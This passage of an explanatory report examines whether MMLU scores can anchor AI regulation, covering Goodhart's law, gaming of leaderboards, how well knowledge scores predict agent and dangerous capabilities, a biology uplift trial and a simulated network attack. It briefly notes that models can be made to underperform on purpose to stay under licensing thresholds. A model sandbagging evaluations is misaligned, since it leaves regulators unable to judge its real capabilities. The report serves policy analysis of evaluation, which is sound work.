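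A legislator could switch to MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more reasoning questions and ten options instead of four. Guessing yields only 10%, and the scores of strong models can differ more. But the 70% line would need to change, because a model must be stronger to get the same score on a harder test. Models eventually score near the maximum on harder tests too, so a law that names a test needs a procedure for replacing that test.

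### Goodhart's law

The problems so far arise even when nobody is trying to change the score, and a rule based on it would give developers a reason to try. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and who selects every case where *M* is at least some threshold *c*. For an MMLU rule, *G* might be a model's real expertise and *M* its score.

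The *regressional* variant needs no bad behaviour at all. If the score equals real ability plus random error, high scores will tend to include some lucky errors. Suppose models' true scores average 68% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and differences in prompts and software add an error with a standard deviation of 2. A measured score of 72% then corresponds, on average, to a true score of

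68 + (4² / (4² + 2²)) × (72 − 68) = 71.2%.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Here it is also small, and better testing makes it smaller.

In the *extremal* variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. MMLU has a similar problem near its ceiling. Between 40% and 80%, a higher score mostly reflects more knowledge, but above 95% a model may be gaining points by matching errors in the answer key.

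The *causal* variant occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between score and ability. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks on two tests without teaching them either subject, so the marks become a weaker measure of what the pupils know. A government that wanted more capable national models and paid developers to train them on exam-style questions would likewise risk raising the models' scores without making them more capable.

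The *adversarial* variant involves somebody else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding the snakes. An MMLU rule is most exposed to this variant because the regulated companies train the models and often run the tests.

A measure can remain useful after it enters a law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure up can still serve the goal. If they are more common, further pushing may achieve nothing (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or do harm (the strong form). Training on the answer key could create a very large gap by raising a weak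 model's score close to 100%. The proof concerns measures that people can push up without limit, so it applies only loosely to a score that stops at 100%. Still, it suggests that a regulator should worry most about the few methods that yield large score gains without any real ability.

### Whether a developer wants a high score or a low one

Whether developers have reason to raise or lower a score depends on how the rule uses it. When a high score brings prestige, customers or official approval, they have reason to raise it, and they can do so by training on questions similar to the test's, or by trying many prompts and publishing the best result.

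The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

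Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 versions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 4 points above the average. Training on similar data also raises scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering the kind of question people ask on Arena, but the researchers conclude that the leaderboard encourages companies to fit their models to its particular features.

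A licensing rule gives developers a reason to score low instead of high, as the drafters of CAIP's 2024 act foresaw. The simplest way to stay below a threshold is weak elicitation, or making little effort to bring out the model's best performance. A company could use a plain prompt when it knows a better one would add several points. It wouldn't have to lie, and it could even cite a respected public protocol. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that developers can also make models underperform on purpose.

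A company's need to attract customers provides some protection against understated scores. A company that advertises 88% will struggle to persuade a regulator that the same model scores 69%. This protection is weaker for small differences, and Gemini Ultra's two scores show how a company could honestly give customers one figure and the government another. There is no such protection for a model that the company uses only internally and never advertises.

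### What the proposed repairs fix

Correcting the questions is the easiest repair. Gema and colleagues published the 5,700 questions they checked, with each error labelled, so testers can leave out the flawed ones. A test of 5,700 questions is slightly less exact, with a standard error of 0.61 points instead of 0.39 at a score of 70%, but that is worth accepting to remove errors in 6.49% of the questions. However, if a statute refers only to "MMLU", lawyers could dispute whether the corrected version counts.

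Keeping test questions secret guards against memorisation. Zhao and colleagues keep 10,000 of their questions secret and publish another 10,000 of similar difficulty. If developers start training on the public questions, their models should score higher on those than on the secret ones, and a regulator could treat the gap as a warning. With 10,000 questions in each half, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 1.3 points, so a regulator would miss slight contamination. At launch, the gaps for the models they tested were within that range. Secrecy doesn't stop a developer who wants a low score from getting one, and the questions won't stay secret if the developer runs the test on its own machines and keeps a copy.

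Independent testing is the strongest answer to selective reporting because the developer no longer chooses the prompt or which result to report. But an outsider may also be worse at getting an unfamiliar model to perform well. If an outside tester had relied on the standard prompt, Claude 3's full-sentence answers might have counted as failures. Under a licensing rule, a mistake of that kind lets a capable model through. The tester therefore needs access to the version that the company will release and some help from the company's engineers, who may have a reason not to give it.

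Standard protocols fix the prompt, the software and the scoring method in advance. They would have removed most of the disagreement over Claude Instant, though the same prompt suits some models better than others. Singh and colleagues would also forbid companies to withdraw scores after submission and limit how many versions they can test privately, for example to three at a time. Both measures would work for a legal test, which a company could otherwise repeat until it got the score it wanted.

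Parupudi recommends publishing a range of scores instead of a single number. A law could then use the top or bottom of the range, depending on the developer's incentive. If a high score brings duties, the law should count the highest result from a short list of approved set-ups, so that the developer gains nothing by using a weak prompt. If a high score brings approval, it should count the lowest. Under either rule, the result depends on which set-ups are on the list, and the regulator would have to defend that choice.

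Regulators would have to build much of this themselves, because current practice falls well short of it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. The review concludes that policymakers cannot yet rely mainly on benchmarks for the assurance they want. The Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which describes the review as covering about 110 studies, lists what a benchmark needs before anyone relies on it, including clear documentation, regularly changed questions to prevent gaming, and strict procedures for checking and updating results.

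Someone also has to keep a protocol working as models change. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software that Mai and Liang used now has a maintenance-mode policy. A university can wind down a research project, but a government that had written the software into a licensing law would have to pay for its upkeep or amend the law.

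## Does a knowledge score predict what a model can do as an agent?

MMLU scores predict agent performance fairly well across models of very different strength, but they predict very little among the leading models, whose scores are close together.

Bleys objected in 2023 that MMLU doesn't test whether a model can plan or pursue a goal. MMLU could still be a good proxy for these abilities if its scores rise and fall with them. Doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes in this way. Researchers have since checked how closely ordinary benchmark scores follow agent scores.

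### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make the best case that benchmarks do predict agent performance. They wanted to forecast how strong models would do on complex tasks without the expense of training any models themselves, so they worked from the scores of existing ones. For agents, the method had four steps:

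1. They collected the scores of 27 chat models on seven ordinary benchmarks. These included MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The other four cover common-sense reasoning and truthfulness.
2. They reduced each model's seven scores to three numbers, called principal components.
3. They set aside the models that did best on the agent tests, roughly the top 10%, and fitted a curve linking the three numbers to the agent scores of the rest.
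4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the models they had set aside.

A principal component is a weighted sum of a model's scores. If models that do well on MMLU usually do well on HumanEval, a chart with one test on each axis and a dot for each model will show a long, thin cloud. The first component runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on it gives its general level. The second runs across the cloud and shows the remaining differences, such as whether a model codes better than its general level would suggest. The same method works for seven benchmarks, with seven axes instead of two.

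The first component's share of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ, depends on the correlation between the tests. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For two tests with equal spread and a positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, so a correlation of 0.6 would give 80%.

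Ruan and colleagues found a similar share in a larger set of 77 models and eight benchmarks, where the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The 27 chat models showed a similar pattern.

The curve in step 3 usually had the form

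agent score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃ + *a*)),

where the *S* values are a model's three components and the fitting procedure chooses *a* and the *b* values. The curve is S-shaped, so it stays between 0 and 1.

The agent tests were AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. The researchers held back GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curve fitted to the remaining models accurately predicted the held-back models' scores, even though the remaining models scored more than 10 points lower.

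This is close to what a regulator would want: a way to predict what a stronger model can do as an agent from cheap tests and the record of weaker models. But one or two held-back models per test are too few to support a firm conclusion. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions before newer models came out, and these were reasonably accurate when later checked against 20 of those models. The checks they report cover tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, but no agent tasks.

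### Coding as well as knowledge

The prediction used all seven benchmarks together. Ruan and colleagues calculated how much each one contributed and found that coding had a large weight for both agent tests. MMLU stood out for AgentBench, and school mathematics stood out for AgentBoard.

Coding and knowledge can move in opposite directions. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on program code, and Lemur is a version that another team adapted for use in agents. Ruan and colleagues list these scores for the largest versions:

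| Model | MMLU | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 69.8% | 29.9% |
| Code Llama 70B | 59.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 63.5% | 31.7% |
| Lemur 70B Chat | 66.0% | 59.2% |

The extra training lowered Code Llama's MMLU score by ten points, taking it further below CAIP's 70% line, but nearly doubled its coding score. Lemur scored 27 points higher than Llama 2's chat version in coding but only 2.5 points higher on MMLU. Coding scores alone don't prove that either model was a better agent. But a regulator who watched only MMLU would have thought Code Llama had become less capable and Lemur had barely changed.

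### A hundred well-chosen questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict agent scores for more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, because agent benchmarks are expensive to run. They estimate that one task on SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real bugs in open-source software, costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An MMLU question costs about 0.6 cents.

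Researchers searched 19 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, for the 100 questions that best predicted scores on each of four agent tests. To check the predictions, they left out each of their 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted a formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, and the method picked the better of two models 84% of the time.

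On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.1 points and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61. The error was small despite the modest correlation because the models' scores were close together. With a correlation of 0.61, typical errors are still about √(1 − 0.61²) = 79% as large as they would be from guessing the average score for every model.

SWE-bench Verified involves no images, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it test visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the models can already handle the coding questions. This makes the visual questions useful to a developer who wants a quick estimate, but they would be a poor basis for a law because a company could change its model's skill with images, and therefore its predicted score, without changing how well it fixes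 bugs. Song and colleagues also warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used, and recommend updating that set of models periodically.

### Similar MMLU scores, different agents

The case against MMLU comes mainly from *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 models' scores on ordinary benchmarks with their scores on agent tests. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B, Seed 1.6 Thinking, LongCat-Flash and Devstral Small. The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench, in which an agent types commands to control a computer; and τ²-bench, in which it handles simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

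Six of the models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. The largest Qwen3 model had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. Qin and colleagues found weak, mostly negative correlations between five ordinary benchmarks and the agent tests. School mathematics scores also failed to match agent performance. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% in mathematics and Kimi K2 scored above 92%, but the two ranked alongside each other on SWE-bench Verified.

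A negative correlation would mean that models with more knowledge tend to be worse agents, but 12 models are too few to establish that. With 12 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some scores were also missing, and the rest came from developers' publications, where Qin and colleagues matched the test harnesses only when possible.

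They also took each model's MMLU score from the base model, which had only been pretrained, and its agent score from the finished product. Between those stages, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and often to use tools, which can transform its performance as an agent without changing the base model's MMLU score. A regulator could avoid this mismatch by giving both tests to the finished model.

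Qin and colleagues then built a different exam by turning records of successful agent runs into nearly 6,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. One type gives the model the first part of a bug-fixing run and asks it to choose the next step. Scores on this exam correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, though the comparison covered fewer models and the researchers were evaluating their own exam. If the result holds up, MMLU's multiple-choice format is not why it is a poor guide to agents, and an inexpensive exam could do better by asking about planning and action.

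### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes. METR estimates the horizon as follows:

1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long they take skilled people.
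2. It has an agent attempt the tasks, usually several times each, and records the successes.
3. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. It finds the time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds on 90% of five-minute tasks. The curve then predicts 10% success on 12-hour tasks, since 12 hours is as many times longer than an hour as five minutes is shorter. The same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so a regulator who needs reliable predictions must also state the success rate.

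| Model | 50% time horizon | Multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 200 |

The first three values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so GPT-5's horizon may be closer to three hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction and is not far below the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure.

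GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Later models could gain at most 13.6 points, or about nine if errors in the answer key limit the best score to roughly 95%. The time horizon, by contrast, grew around 200-fold (7.7 doublings) over about three years.

If MMLU scores had risen steadily from 86.4% to 95.1% over those doublings, each doubling of the time horizon would correspond to a gain of only 1.1 points. Mai and Liang found differences of up to five points between two tests of the same model. On this scale, a five-point difference would correspond to a time horizon more than 20 times as long. The two measures might still rank these four models in the same order, but nobody could confidently infer an agent's time horizon from its MMLU score.

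### How both results can be right

The likely explanation is restriction of range, in which a correlation that is strong across a wide range of scores becomes weak within a narrow part of it. Universities have the same problem when they check whether entrance exams predict degree results, because they can follow only the students they admitted, nearly all of whom did well in the exam.

Suppose the correlation between MMLU and agent scores is 0.9 across all models, and set the total variance of agent scores to 1. Differences in MMLU then account for 0.9² = 0.81 of it, and everything else for 0.19. Now keep only a group of models whose MMLU scores have a fifth of the original spread. Because variance depends on the square of the spread, MMLU's part shrinks to

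0.81 × 0.2² = 0.032.

The other 0.19 of the variance is unchanged, since models still differ in their training on code, tool use and other factors. MMLU now accounts for 0.032 of the total 0.222, or about 15%, and the correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.38. The relationship between knowledge and agent performance is the same as before, but the models no longer differ enough in knowledge for it to explain much of the variation in their performance.

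The 0.9 is an assumption, but a fifth of the spread is realistic. The 27 chat models that Ruan and colleagues studied scored from 26% to 86% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Most of the models that Qin and colleagues compared scored between 80% and 90%, where a standard deviation of about three points is plausible.

Restriction of range predicts a weak positive correlation, but Qin and colleagues found mostly negative ones. Chance could explain some of the difference. If the true correlation were 0.38, a sample of 12 models would produce a negative one about one time in nine. The results also share the same models, so an unusual sample would affect them all. Some developers may also concentrate on knowledge and others on agents, which could create a real trade-off.

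Which correlation matters depends on the decision. MMLU works reasonably well for broad sorting, such as exempting models that score 30% and looking more closely at those that score 85%. It is much less useful for predicting which of this year's leading models can carry out a long project unaided. With a correlation of 0.38, its predictions would be only about 8% more accurate than guessing the average for every model. CAIP meant its 70% line for frontier models, where regulators would need this second kind of prediction.

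### Is acting a separate ability?

If all benchmarks reflected one general ability, a knowledge test would at least measure that ability, and a harder test could spread the scores out again. But if acting as an agent is a separate ability, a harder knowledge test won't help much to predict it.

Most studies find a strong general factor, a single underlying ability inferred from how scores rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose study is reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributed 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results to such a factor. Part of this reflects progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.82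 to 0.71.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 80% among models released from April to September 2024 and to 64% among later ones. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

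The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. Restriction of range could also produce a drop like this, since the leading models of late 2024 all scored near the top of MMLU. When Krakauer added models one at a time without splitting them into periods, the first component never fell below 90% on the same four tests.

Krakauer then subtracted the general factor to see which tests were still correlated. Competition mathematics and advanced science were, at 0.59, as were school mathematics and coding, at 0.53. MMLU belonged to neither pair, and its remaining correlation with coding was −0.40. Subtracting a shared component from five tests pushes the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive correlations are therefore more informative than MMLU's negative ones,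 which are weak evidence that knowledge comes at the expense of coding.

None of these calculations included an agent test. Krakauer had SWE-bench Verified scores for only about a fifth of the 39 models in the full data set, too few to use. The nearest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who noticed that GLM-4.5 and LongCat-Flash did well on two very different kinds of work, command-line tasks and customer service. That hints at a general skill in acting as an agent, but two models are too few to show that this skill is separate from other abilities.

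The evidence about what MMLU itself measures is better. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used item response theory to analyse how 1,000 open models answered 14,042 of its questions. This method, from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They concluded that the overall score mainly reflects recall of facts, and that it favours models built for recall over those that reason steadily. They used features of each question's text to judge how much reasoning it needs, which is an indirect method. Still, if they are right, two models with the same MMLU score may differ considerably in how well they work through a problem.

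### What acting demands

Song and colleagues classified benchmarks by which of 11 abilities they require. In their judgement, MMLU requires two, reasoning and following instructions. SWE-bench Verified requires those two and seven more, including planning, using tools, combining information from long texts, checking work and recovering from errors.

An agent like the one that fixed the online shop's discount bug has to turn each decision into an exact command, because a command with one wrong file name does nothing useful. Qin and colleagues tested this by showing base models part of a bug-fixing run and asking for the next command, word for word. Kimi K2, which had the best average on their software questions, matched the recorded command only 30% of the time. This understates its ability, since other commands might also have worked.

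Agents can also lose information during long tasks. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, describes how new material can push earlier information out of the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. An agent that loses its original instructions this way may work competently on the wrong thing. The survey gives no measurements of how often this happens in current products.

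The earlier estimate for an agent that takes 20 steps and never catches its own mistakes used the formula *p*^*n*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps. Over longer tasks, small changes in *p* matter a great deal:

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
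| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Halving an agent's error rate at each step doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes that length ten times as long. The same improvement would add less than a point to the score on an exam with one answer per question, and MMLU is too inexact to detect a change that small. This is one way time horizons could grow 200-fold while knowledge scores had little room to rise.

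These figures apply to tasks in which every step is equally hard and the agent never corrects a mistake. If the agent in the first row noticed and repaired four out of five of its mistakes, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 82%. A developer can improve error recovery without retraining the model, for example with a harness that runs the software's tests after every change. The model could then complete more than twice as many of its tasks, though its MMLU score would be unchanged.

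## Does a knowledge score show whether a model is dangerous?

A high MMLU score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because the test has very few questions on dangerous abilities and because causing harm takes more than knowledge. A low score is more useful because it suggests that a general-purpose model lacks dangerous abilities, though this inference fails for specialised models.

### What the questions cover

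Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists abilities and tendencies that could contribute to them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many questions in six benchmarks relate to each ability or tendency. The six were MMLU, Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning), CommonsenseQA, BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts).

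Together the benchmarks had 194,955 questions, so the researchers used a language model to label them. They first labelled 597 questions by hand and compared the labels of three language models with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, and it then labelled the full set. These are some of the results:

| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
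| Lack of reliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN abilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column weights each benchmark equally, so that MMLU's size does not give it more influence than the others. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

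The large numbers at the top of the table mean less than they seem to. MMLU supplies more than 80% of the questions counted as testing hallucination, mostly because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a false statement. Any exam with factual questions would test for hallucination by that standard. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up.

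The researchers had to decide which abilities belong to each of the four systemic risks, because the Code does not specify this, so their totals for these risks need similar care. They counted hallucination and bias under harmful manipulation, which gave that risk 88.2% of all questions. Loss of control got 844 questions, or 0.4%. All but 31 of them were labelled "misalignment", and most of those 813 questions test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

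### How far to trust the labels

On capabilities, the human experts agreed with 78% of Gemini's labels, and Gemini found 76% of theirs. This is decent agreement, but the figures combine all the capabilities. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern CBRN weapons, the experts' sample of 597 questions probably contained none, so the comparison can't show whether Gemini recognises such questions. An ability could be absent from that sample and still appear in nearly 1,000 questions in the full collection.

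Gemini also labelled 9,502 questions as tests of handling images, sound or other media, and these account for 81% of all its capability labels. Most of these labels were wrong, because the questions only describe such material in words, as a geometry question might describe a diagram.

Prandi and colleagues also overcount MMLU's questions, listing 115,700 although the exam has about 16,000. They probably included the practice questions that come with the download, which are taken from other tests and don't count toward a model's MMLU score.

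The three zeros are believable anyway, because a one-step exam question can be about self-replication but gives a model no chance to copy itself. The zeros also depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, but none of these tests is among the six benchmarks. The study therefore shows that popular public benchmarks barely cover the gravest risks in the Code. Prandi and colleagues recognise that companies may still test for those risks in other ways, often confidentially.

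Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, turned the duties in the AI Act into technical requirements and looked for a benchmark to test each one. They found no good test for some duties. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" explainability but does not define how much is appropriate, and researchers lack suitable tools for measuring explainability.

When Guldimann and colleagues ran their suite on 12 language models, the smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all 12 did poorly on fairness. The suite's capability benchmarks were thorough, but others, such as those for privacy, were often too simple to support a conclusion.

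COMPL-AI includes a robustness version of MMLU, which checks whether a model still answers correctly after small changes to the questions. This is a better use of MMLU in regulation than a licensing threshold, which treats knowledge as a sign of danger. A model that knows little but answers consistently can do well on the robustness test. But COMPL-AI does not determine which models pose a systemic risk, a question Guldimann and colleagues set aside, and it is not an official compliance tool.

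### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A specialised knowledge test might show whether a model is dangerous better than MMLU does. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The questions came from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

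*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

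The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. They had no protocol and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

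The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record in forecasting, who were also too optimistic. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts were 27% with language models and 12% without.

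At the success rates observed, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, it had a 73% chance.

The other results slightly favour the language-model group. In that group 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, which just missed statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the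 main result.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real work harder. But the participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those who could upload images to the model never did. More practised users might have got more help from the model.

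### Why the scores overstated the help

One explanation is that people don't get everything a model can offer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a separate study of biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone.

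Another common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to hold and move things.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that bad advice mattered too. They used the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a step that needs no manual skill, choosing which pieces of DNA to join. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as getting this right, but many of them had ordered extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. They found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work.

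Twelve people completed the DNA task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But Rodriguez and colleagues point out that some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual work anyway.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that a new trial might therefore show a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

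In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it until they were given a one-sentence hint. The test has only 20 tasks, each agent tried them once, and the criteria reflect what one laboratory decided, though another choice might have been just as good.

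Inexperience is still not a dependable safeguard. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the people without language models learned to grow cells in eight weeks, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor.

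A regulator who had set a trigger on virology scores in early 2025 would have acted before there was good evidence that models helped novices much in the laboratory. The trigger would still have been a reasonable early warning if it had only required a company to run further tests.

### A simulated network attack

The comparison is more direct in cyber security, because an agent can carry out an attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests this with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same company, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

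Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A real network may also be harder to attack, since its owners can notice an intruder and respond. Still, a model that sometimes completes an attack poses a different problem from one that typically gets halfway, because many attackers gain little until the last step.

This change could hardly have shown up in MMLU scores. Prandi and colleagues found 29 questions on offensive cyber abilities in the MMLU collection. Even if all 29 are in the exam, a model that went from getting every one wrong to getting every one right would gain only 0.2 points. Chance alone typically moves a score of 90% by about 0.25 points. A better model might also gain points in other subjects, but leading models had little room left to improve.

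A harder exam on computer security would leave more room for scores to rise, but it would still test one answer at a time. By the earlier formula, an agent that never corrects a mistake must succeed 96.3% of the time at each of the 32 steps to finish 3 attempts in 10. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3 in 100.

### Ruling models out

The best argument for general scores is that they can identify models that are probably not dangerous. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that general ability correlates with many tests related to safety and risk. The paper mainly criticised safety benchmarks because, as Prandi and colleagues summarise the finding, models often get high safety scores by being larger and more capable, so a rising score may not reflect any work on safety. But the same kind of correlation helps a regulator screen out weak models. The general factor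 that Ruan and colleagues and others found in benchmark scores also supports this use, since models that are weak at most things are seldom very strong at one.

A simple calculation shows why a low score can be informative when a high one isn't. Put general ability and some dangerous skill on scales where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that both follow a bell curve. Call a model dangerous if its dangerous skill is above 1, which is true of about 16% of models. If the correlation between the two is *r*, models with a general score of *g* have an average dangerous skill of *r* × *g*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The chance that a model is dangerous is then:

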